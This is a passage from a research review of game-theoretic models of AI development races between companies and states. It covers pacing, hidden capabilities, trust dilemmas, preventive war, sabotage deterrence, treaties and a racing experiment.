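In models where each firm chooses only once, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race. They can avoid this if each sees the other's speed immediately and responds to a breach by racing. Because the rival would then race too, the payoff from breaking away falls from 25 to 11.1, below the 13.3 from pacing. With immediate observation, 0.025 is therefore the point at which pacing becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by abandoning it alone.

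But racing is still an equilibrium too. A firm that expects its rival to race regardless does better by racing as well. In this example that remains true until the hazard passes 0.075. Fudenberg and Koh show that there are three regions in general:

| Hazard | In this example | What firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.025 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.025 to 0.075 | Either racing or pacing |
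| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.075 | Pacing, but not racing regardless of the rival |

Where the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, a constant "effective hazard" stands in for it, set at the rate that would make racing worth the same. In the highest region, the danger is so great that a leading firm would slow down for a while even if its rival never did, because a short period of safety is worth more to it than the part of its lead it would give up.

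The middle region matters most for the control belief because its width, (1 − g)β, depends on how much a rival's progress hurts. Someone who thinks that losing would mean permanent subordination has a very large β. If β rises to 0.30 and α to 0.35, joint growth is still 0.05 and pacing still becomes possible at a hazard of 0.025, but racing now remains an equilibrium up to 0.175. On these assumptions, the belief makes it easier for the firms to end up racing even though they could still cooperate.

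Faster safety progress helps. If the threshold moves at 0.8 of full speed, the original cutoffs of 0.025 and 0.075 fall to 0.01 and 0.03. Patience also helps when the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the greater dangers later in a race.

Cooperation between the firms can be unsafe. Fudenberg and Koh find that in part of the middle region, firms can earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. Profit-seeking firms might therefore agree on something more dangerous than staying at the threshold. But the only harm from a disaster that the model includes is the firms' own lost profits. Firms that also cared about everyone else's losses would find pacing easier to sustain.

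### Hidden capabilities

The threat of a race deters a breach only if the rival notices the breach reasonably soon. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profits and create risk. During the lag, a firm can race in secret and build a lead its rival cannot close.

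Their formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can last. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.10, that lag is about three months at a hazard of 0.026, 16 months at 0.03 and 4.4 years at 0.04. At a hazard of 0.075 or more, pacing can last however long the lag is. Greater danger makes hidden progress less of a problem because a secret race is more likely to end in disaster.

A larger β makes the lag more of a problem. With β at 0.30 and α at 0.35, the longest tolerable lag at a hazard of 0.04 drops from 4.4 years to about 15 months. None of these figures is a forecast, since nobody knows the real hazard or how much one company's progress hurts another. But they show that a lag of a few months could be harmless or could end cooperation, depending on quantities that developers can only guess at.

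Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic was a step in this direction, but redactions limited what rivals could learn from it. To reassure others that it is holding back, a firm has to disclose some of the information it would most like to keep from them.

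### Trust when stopping is permanent

In the model in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms develops AI at full speed until it chooses to stop, and it can never restart. The danger comes only from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped, though they keep earning from what they have already built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 0.25, and the hazard rises over time. A firm whose rival has stopped will continue alone only until the hazard reaches 0.5. At that level, either firm can stop, knowing that the other will stop at once.

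Even so, they continue past the point that would be best for both. Their joint profits grow at a rate of only 0.25, so both would gain by stopping together when the hazard reaches that level. They can't do this because the first to stop can't punish a rival that continues. Fudenberg and Koh expect that firms able to restart could use the threat of doing so to support an earlier stop, although the ability to restart could also prolong a race. This is why *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which firms can always resume, allows both more cooperation and more racing.

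Slow news is another problem because a firm that stops falls behind while its rival, not yet aware of this, races on and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium. In the paper's numerical example, which has a constant hazard of 1, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years if time is measured in years. That hazard is extreme, with disaster expected after one year of racing, and it makes even slow cooperation attractive. With faster news, a race always ends, but each firm would prefer to stop second, so both may race somewhat too long.

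Distrust does more damage. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be facing a rival that will never stop, whatever the danger. With the same hazard and an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

| Confidence that the rival is rational | Outcome for two rational firms |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | They race until disaster |
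| About 9% to 17% | They may stop at once or never stop |
| Above about 17% | They may stop at once, and the chance that they never stop has an upper limit that falls as trust grows |

At 50% confidence, that limit is about 4%. These thresholds look easy to meet only because the hazard is so high. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, each firm needs to be about 38% confident before any stopping is possible. A less dangerous technology therefore requires more trust, because a firm that stops alone gives up a race it had a better chance of surviving.

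Faster detection can make cooperation harder. With confidence at about 8%, the firms can agree to stop together if detection takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes one year, they can't, because the wait is short enough that each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Cooperation becomes possible again when the average delay drops below about seven months, because a firm can then risk stopping first and letting its rival follow. Partial transparency between rivals that deeply distrust each other may therefore be worse than very little or a great deal.

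In most of these cases, greater danger encourages restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh also sketch a variant in which it can prolong the race. In that variant, the danger persists after both firms stop, so each firm weighs the gain from continuing against only the danger that continuing would add. A high but constant risk therefore does not stop the race, and raising the risk by the same amount at every stage makes the race last longer, because firms have less future to protect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, safety eventually catches up when firms pause, so pausing does reduce the danger.

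### When the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy AGI. The paper models two states, each deciding whether to deploy first. The leader takes most or all of the AGI's value if it is safe, but both states suffer the same catastrophe if it isn't.

Suppose a safe AGI is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the follower, the chance that it is safe is 80%, deployment costs 10, and a catastrophe would cost each side 1,000. The expected payoffs are:

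- deploying first: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 − 10 = −130
- following: −0.2 × 1,000 = −200

Deploying first is better by 70, even though the leader expects a loss from it. If the damage from catastrophe is 2,000, the payoffs are −330 and −400, and the difference is still 70 because the expected damage is in both payoffs and cancels out. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of values at which a state deploys despite an expected loss. In this example it runs from 12.5 to 262.5, and doubling the damage extends it to 512.5.

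The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on comparing leading only with following. A state that holds back faces the same danger as one that deploys, which implies that its rival is certain to deploy instead. The comparison omits the payoff if nobody deploys, which is 0 here. Tan acknowledges this, describing the rival's acceleration as the default in a race that has already begun. Tan contrasts this approach with a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two sides choose before the race starts and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would exceed the first mover's gain.

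Relaxing the assumption makes the size of the catastrophe matter again. If the rival deploys with probability q when the first state holds back, holding back is worth −200q, and deploying is better only if q is above 65%. If the catastrophe is a loss of 2,000, q has to be above 82.5%. So a worse catastrophe deters deployment, provided each side thinks the other might match its restraint. Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about danger because, in their models, a firm that slows down or stops can change what its rival does next.

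The same assumption weakens Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would do little to slow the race. The prediction would follow from the model if such a disaster only made both sides think a catastrophe would be worse. But the disaster might also convince each side that the other had become more cautious, which would lower q.

Tan's result on mutual suspicion is harder to dismiss. Suppose a state believes its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. Deploying first still yields −130, but following now yields −300, so the advantage of going first rises from 70 to 170. If the payoff from a catastrophe is −2,000, the advantage is 270. A greater danger can therefore give developers a reason to hurry if they think they are more careful than their rivals, even if they have no desire to rule the world.

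Tan assumes that longer safety research makes AGI more likely to be safe, but compares the leader with the follower at a single moment, so the benefit to both of waiting another year does not affect the decision to go first. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe study this benefit directly in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper on a race to implement a risky technology in which waiting allows further learning.

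Tan expects monitoring to help at first, because a leader that can verify that its rival is years behind can take its time over safety. But near the end of the race, a state that is behind and sees its rival about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid being dominated. The paper therefore recommends combining verification with an agreement to share the prize. A penalty that falls only on the state that deploys an unsafe system would also help, since its rival would bear no equal loss to cancel it out. To produce the best outcome for the two states together, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe, and Tan concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover that.

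### How much slower a common rule would be

The laboratories in Gan's model choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other, but the model quantifies what they would gain by acting together. It covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with an assumed 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, each would put only 0.06% of its computing power into capability research. They would finish in 69 months, and the risk would be 6%. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the risk would still be 47%.

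Two forces make the laboratories race faster than they would under a common rule. Each wants to improve its odds of winning the prize (the contest), and each counts only a third of the hazard that its own research creates (the shared hazard). Gan separates them by removing one at a time:

| Forces at work | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both | 75% |
| Shared hazard only | 12% |
| Contest only | 33% |
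| Neither | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39%, so the contest's average share is 65%. The order matters this much because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two-thirds of the danger responds three times as strongly to any private reason for speed. When the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share falls to 44%, and the shared hazard becomes the larger influence.

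The contest's large role is also partly built into the calculation. Gan has no measurement of how much a head start improves a laboratory's chance of winning, so Gan assumes that racing laboratories devote 50% of their computing power to capability research and sets the contest's strength to make that choice optimal. For 50% to be optimal, a laboratory must be willing to turn down a one-month delay that would cut the cumulative hazard by almost 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the shared hazard together account for only 0.75 of those points, so the contest must account for the rest. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, impatience and the shared hazard alone lead laboratories to devote more than 50%, and no contest strength is consistent with the assumption.

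In the fitted contest, a one-year lead over two level rivals raises a laboratory's chance of winning only to 55%, from a third when all three are level. People who hold the control belief imagine something much closer to winner-takes-all. If Gan's other assumptions are roughly right, ordinary commercial competition would be enough to produce a very fast race, so we could infer little from seeing one about whether the belief was driving it.

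In the model, laboratories that published every capability finding immediately would slow to the pace of the common rule. No laboratory could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each would also bear the full hazard of its own research, because its findings would advance everyone at once. Gan calls this an ideal form of open source. In practice, releases come late, companies keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. The model also covers only catastrophes caused by a failure to control AI, so it leaves out the harm people might do deliberately with published findings.

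Restraint by one laboratory achieves far less than a common rule binding all three. If only one laboratory adopts the rule's research share, its two rivals cut their own shares only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the improvement under the common rule.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed, so each laboratory gains as much as before from going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by increasing safety work. If every laboratory raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%, even though they would also raise their capability research to 75%. Adding a common rule on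 speed to the same safety effort would lower the chance to 4%.

Gan adds that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail too, because each signatory would gain by breaking it. That follows from a model in which nobody can retaliate. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a pledge can hold without enforcement if the danger is high enough and the signatories can see one another's progress. The accord's audits might help them see it if companies shared the results, but the accord does not require companies to publish them.

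### Conditions for cooperation

Before any of these models appeared, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, listed five conditions that make AI companies more likely to cooperate on safety. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. Companies cooperate more readily when they:

- are confident that others will cooperate
- expect a lot from mutual cooperation
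- would lose little if others failed to reciprocate
- would gain little by exploiting others' cooperation
- expect mutual defection to turn out badly

The earlier payoff table shows how these conditions interact. If the firms choose their speeds once, no amount of confidence in its rival makes pacing worthwhile for a firm, because racing gives it a higher payoff both when the rival paces (25 against 13.3) and when the rival races (11.1 against 6.1). If each firm can see the other and respond at once, a firm that breaks away gets 11.1 instead of 25, and its rival can start racing too and get 11.1 instead of 6.1. Pacing is then the better choice as long as there is any chance that the rival will also pace. Here monitoring meets the third and fourth conditions, and the firms need only a little trust in addition.

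*Racing to Ruin* most strongly supports the condition about confidence, since firms that distrust each other enough race until disaster in every equilibrium. Every model here supports reducing the gain from exploiting others. A smaller gain explains why a short lag protects pacing, why a weaker contest slows Gan's laboratories, and why Tan recommends sharing the prize. The value of mutual cooperation matters most directly in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where faster safety progress makes pacing more profitable and easier to sustain.

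The models disagree about whether greater danger encourages restraint. It makes pacing easier in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and brings an earlier stop in the main version of *Racing to Ruin*. It does not change the timing of deployment in Tan's basic model, and it speeds up deployment by states that think their rivals are careless. Warnings about catastrophe are therefore most likely to promote restraint among developers who think their rivals share the concern and would reciprocate.

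Askell and colleagues also expect cooperation to be harder between close rivals, because a small breach could change who wins. Armstrong and colleagues' one-choice model supports this view. Under the pacing strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, however, the leader waits for the follower, and lasting cooperation begins only once they are level. Although cheating is more tempting when rivals are close, a close rival is also better able to retaliate.

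This kind of cooperation depends on developers having time to respond to each other. Askell and colleagues note that repeated dealings usually make cooperation easier, but very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play only once. People who expect an intelligence explosion are the most likely to hold the control belief. A developer who expects the decisive period to last a few weeks can't count on noticing a rival's breach in time to respond, so it has much less reason to trust in pacing than one who expects the same changes to take ten years.

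## What the belief implies for war, deterrence and alliances between states

States can do things to a rival that companies can't. A government that fears losing an AI race can speed up its own development, block the rival's supply of chips, or sabotage or bomb its data centres. It can also ally with the leading state or propose that everyone stop. The control belief gives states a reason for each of these, and no higher authority can enforce agreements between them.

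### Why a coming shift in power can start a war

A security dilemma arises because a state can rarely prove that its preparations are defensive. In the standard account, from 1978, Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when nobody can tell defensive arms from offensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. AI makes it very hard to tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Rendall and colleagues point out that governments can't count AI systems as they count missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. If one has also secretly hacked the other's military systems, both may enter a crisis expecting to win.

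Private research can cause the same fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's superhuman Go program. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing may therefore see a company's competition for customers as a government's attempt to gain dominance.

War can also start when both sides understand the situation perfectly. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost each of them 10. Each can expect 40 from fighting now, but a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence can expect to keep only 5. The rival would rather promise 45 than fight, but once it has superintelligence, nothing could stop it from breaking the promise and taking 95. So the declining state attacks, even though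 both states would have preferred the bargain. This is a preventive war, and political scientists call its cause a commitment problem.

Nuclear weapons make such a war much less attractive. If the damage to each side would be 60, fighting is worth −10, which is worse than keeping 5 by waiting. But a government that expects permanent subjugation may value waiting at −20, and would then prefer even a nuclear war. The belief that advanced AI can be controlled lowers the value of waiting.

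In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework considers the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. Import AI, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, quotes their conclusion that the danger is greatest if leaders think AGI will bring extremely fast economic growth and military dominance, particularly if they also expect the change to be sudden and the first country's lead to last. Leaders with all these expectations would hold something very close to the control belief.

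They also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, possibly because AGI would give its owner better ways to disable a rival's programme. A winner who wanted permanent control would need to keep everyone else from catching up, so with rivals only a few months behind, it might have to act against them almost at once.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a nuclear power would go to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, particularly while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war between the United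 States and China.

A race could also make accidental nuclear war more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if a government merely believes that AI has revealed the positions of its submarines and missiles, it may put its forces on hair-trigger alert. Rendall and colleagues add that a weaker state might automate its launch decisions, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent.

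### The case for a coalition of democracies

Some people who expect AI to decide the balance of power think the best outcome is for democracies to win clearly. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei described an "entente strategy" for achieving this. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting form of the advantage democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

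The strategy's supporters assume that somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever democracies do. They argue that if an autocracy built it first, it could use AI to make repression permanent, and that a coalition with a comfortable lead could also slow down without falling behind. Aschenbrenner made this last argument too, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei still wanted to deny China advanced chips but also stressed the danger that democratic governments would turn AI on their own citizens.

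Armstrong and colleagues' model supports the claim that a bigger lead leaves more room for precautions. But a coalition that isolates its rival may also increase enmity. In the model, if the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 50%. The offer to share benefits is therefore essential, because it is the part of the strategy that could keep enmity low.

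Rendall and colleagues question how such a plan would work. Aschenbrenner's version requires the United States to reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and then to intimidate China into accepting a safety regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. It also assumes that the United States would still care about a safety regime once it was dominant.

A rival also has to believe the coalition's promises. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could credibly promise not to engage in "trampling", their word for using a decisive advantage to destroy another country's sovereignty. The consequences of breaking a promise may be serious today but trivial compared with what a dominant state could gain by breaking it. Leaders are also replaced, and power may change those who stay. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary,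 especially if the country benefited.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful about a rival that is uncertain. Suppose China thinks there is a 30% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance is 6%. Measures that halved the last figure would cut the total to 3%, which might be enough to prevent an attack, and they might need to work only until China caught up. Reassurance that would satisfy a government that doubts the control belief may therefore do little for one that is certain of it.

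### The argument that racing defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue against racing using the assumptions behind it. They suppose that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival would then see an American project to build superintelligence as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished.

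Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and they find a problem with each. First, the rival might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no need to race. Second, the project might stay secret, which is unlikely given its data centres, energy use and staff. Third, the rival might think it could win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Spying by the rival would either help it keep up or, if it failed, give it more reason to attack.

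If advanced AI would give its owner a decisive advantage, losing control of it would also be more dangerous, because a system that could defeat every army could defeat its maker's too. The system would probably have to improve very fast to get so far ahead, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even a controllable system would give the few people running it the same advantage over their own country's courts and voters. If the United States won, this could end American democracy, which the victory was meant to protect.

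Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma (often called a stag hunt), in which each would rather hold back if the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing no matter what the other does. The table compares the illustrative payoffs in their paper with the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

| What happens | Payoff to a state in a prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in a trust dilemma |
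|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. If the payoff from mutual restraint were only 3, it would need to be more than 50% confident. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state should not hold back even if it is certain that its rival will.

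The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a state gets if it races alone. Katzke and Futerman think war, loss of control and domestic tyranny make racing alone much worse than mutual restraint. Someone who expects to win quickly and safely would value racing alone far more, and if its payoff were above 10, the situation would again be a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon finds that the race to AGI could be one.

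### What a defender of racing can reply

One of Katzke and Futerman's own examples supports the case they argue against. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. Building superintelligence would then halve the chance of an outcome that bad, from 20% to 10%. A government that accepts these assumptions and cares only about that chance should build it.

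Small changes to the assumptions reverse the conclusion. Waiting would be safer if building the AI also carried a 20% risk of provoking a ruinous war, which would bring the total risk to 28%, or if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5%. The example shows that a rational state might race despite a substantial risk of extinction, but it doesn't give a general reason to race.

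A defender of racing can also say that if China races anyway, American restraint would avoid only some of the danger while giving up the chance to win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that no rival is certain to race, and that a rival is much less likely to race if the other side holds back. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

A later version of their payoff table lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint, because they doubt that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. If both sides race, each still gets 1, and a side that holds back alone still gets 0. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if it makes the rival more likely to hold back too.

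If the rival would hold back 80% of the time in response to restraint but only 40% in response to racing, restraint is worth 2.4 and racing 1.8. If the figures are 60% and 50%, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 2.0. The case against racing depends on the rival being able to see restraint and willing to return it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave out the possibility that extinction would be much worse than losing to a rival, and including it would strengthen their case.

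A more moderate defender of racing might plan to stay ahead and slow down when the systems become dangerous. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, tests that reveal a danger are of little use unless the developer can stop. A close race makes stopping harder, so the plan needs a lead large enough to allow a slowdown and a government willing to let that lead shrink.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect a sudden and complete military advantage. Someone who expects AI to improve gradually, and to strengthen a country's economy and military without making it dominant, has less reason to fear a preventive attack. They also have less reason to rush, because a country that fell behind could catch up.

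### How bad losing control would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate when two self-interested states would choose to pause. In their model, a state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while one that wins after pausing has none. Winning safely is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states some amount C. For two equally capable states, their formulas give these thresholds:

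| Assumptions | Both race if C is below | Each pauses whatever the other does if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gets nothing, and small leads matter a lot | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The loser gets nothing, but luck matters more | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust dilemma. A state that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of 0 in the first and third rows, so it races. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies a C below 0. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view when discussing the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to gamble with humanity's survival. The control belief encourages racing most when the people who hold it also consider defeat worse than extinction.

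A moderate lead can make agreement harder. Suppose C is 2 and the conditions in the first row apply. Two evenly matched states could agree to pause. But a state with a lead of 0.2 would win 88% of the time if both paused. It prefers to pause even if its rival races, which would cut its chance of winning to 62%. The weaker state prefers to race, because it would have only a 12% chance of winning if both paused. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". This is a problem for the entente strategy because the lead that makes a coalition more willing to slow down may make its rival less willing.

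The model makes pausing look easier than it would be. In the model, both states can still win after they pause, so the pause is a slower and perfectly safe way to build superintelligence. A moratorium that stopped development would remove the chance to win as well as the danger. States in the model also choose only once, so they can't retaliate or gradually build trust.

### Deterrence by sabotage

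States that don't trust each other might still use threats to stop one another from seeking sole control of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Each state would expect its rivals to disable any project with that aim, so none would try. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), attacks could escalate from hacking and corrupting models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains, though the threat alone might be enough.

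*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the argument into three claims: China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will sabotage the American project to prevent this, and the United States will back down rather than risk a third world war. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true is about 51%.

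The first claim is the control belief, held by the weaker side. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly observe that MAIM works only if the main powers already believe in it. A government that saw AI as an ordinary technology would have no reason to attack a rival's data centres, and wouldn't expect an attack on its own. The belief could therefore restrain states that would otherwise race, but only if they thought their rivals were frightened enough to attack.

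Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Their intelligence about each other's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could prevent the strike. Each side would therefore watch the other anxiously and have a reason to attack early.

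AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to critics of MAIM that spying on rival technology and preparing ways to disrupt it is already part of intelligence agencies' job. It also argues that threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance is self-defence. Both points may be right, but they don't show that sabotage would work or that the attacked state wouldn't retaliate.

Quieter forms of sabotage, such as hacking, may also become less effective. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect developers to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. If that made hacking useless, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left. They also expect better algorithms and hardware to reduce the need for large data centres, so even successful deterrence would do little more than gain time. That time could still be valuable if researchers used it to make AI safer, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum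 don't rule deterrence out.

Mazarr's comparison with nuclear deterrence especially weakens the case for MAIM. MAIM relies on the threat of striking first, whereas neither superpower in the Cold War gained by striking first because each could retaliate after an attack. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, keep roughly level, and protect their infrastructure and societies against AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise emphasises resilience over winning the race or limiting its pace.

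These proposals depend on superintelligence arriving gradually, as Mazarr expects. If a small lead could become decisive within weeks, states might be unable to stay roughly level. Protecting data centres could also look like preparation for a race that nobody else could stop, because a well-defended AI project might preserve a state's ability to win, rather than its ability to retaliate, which is what nuclear submarines preserve.

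### Agreements to stop or slow down

A treaty could give states some of the security they would otherwise seek by racing or making threats. Katzke and Futerman doubt that states could control AI in general, because its military and civilian uses are hard to separate. They are more optimistic about a treaty limited to superintelligence, which would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the everyday economy. Inspectors could then check for forbidden projects without learning much about a country's other military secrets.

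Since 2024, commercial AI products have become harder to distinguish from steps towards superintelligence, because leading companies sell the same kinds of models that they use to speed up AI research. Inspectors would have to tell the two apart, often in the same data centre. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would also make a treaty harder to enforce.

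The type of dilemma determines how strict a treaty has to be. In a trust dilemma, imperfect inspections may be enough, because no state wants to race unless it suspects that the other is racing. Katzke and Futerman therefore see little need for strong enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want penalties as well as inspections. They argue that if AGI might bring a decisive advantage, the penalties would have to be very strong and perhaps apply even to fairly small violations. A government that strongly holds the control belief would probably want the stricter treaty, because it would expect even brief cheating to do permanent damage.

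Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement in November 2025 that follows the strict approach. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training, track chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. The researchers concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Rendall and colleagues list *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, among several proposals for international restrictions or a moratorium.

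Others look for narrower arrangements. Some contributors to the Perry World House volume think traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI and propose an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds that shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation to stop AGI from spreading.

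Some cooperation doesn't require a treaty. No state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to give away methods that make AI safer. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety methods would reduce the danger even if the race continued. However, developers might give up some of the added safety to go faster, as the laboratories in Gan's model do.

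### What less powerful states can do

Most countries can't win a race to superintelligence, and most have no nuclear weapons to deter the winner. Under the entente strategy, a coalition offers them protection and a share of the benefits in return for their support. If the coalition is likely to win whatever these countries do, joining may seem the obvious choice.

But the coalition's leader might not keep its promises to its allies either. Some allies have leverage now, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing the most advanced chips and Taiwan makes many of those chips. They would lose this leverage if the leader's AI learned to design and build replacements. Allies would therefore do well to demand benefits in advance, such as data centres on their own territory, their own copies of the models, or a share in decisions about when to slow down.

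Joining the coalition also carries risks that a promised share of the profits doesn't cover. Each new ally strengthens the coalition, which may frighten its rival into racing harder or attacking. Members would suffer if war followed or if the leader lost control of its AI, even though they may have had no say in the decisions that led there.

Middle powers could instead combine their money and talent to build advanced AI themselves. That would make it harder for any one state to dominate, because it would have to stay ahead of the whole group. It would also add another competitor to the race, which raises the risk in most of the models discussed earlier.

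Using their combined leverage to slow the race would avoid that problem. Countries that supply chips or chip-making machines could make sales conditional on inspections, and countries outside both blocs could provide inspectors whom Washington and Beijing might trust more than each other's. They couldn't force either power to stop, and a supplier that tried would face heavy pressure from both. But in a trust dilemma, each power would willingly hold back if it were confident enough that the other was doing the same, and outside inspectors could help provide that confidence.

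## Experiments, simulation games and surveys

The models of racing assume that people see their incentives clearly and act on them. Experiments can test this by having people compete in a small race for real money. Role-play games and surveys provide weaker evidence. The games show how people behave when they play presidents or chief executives, and the surveys show which policies people support after hearing that a race has begun.

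### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Each round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so players didn't know when it would end. They could see each other's last move, earnings, progress and accumulated risk.

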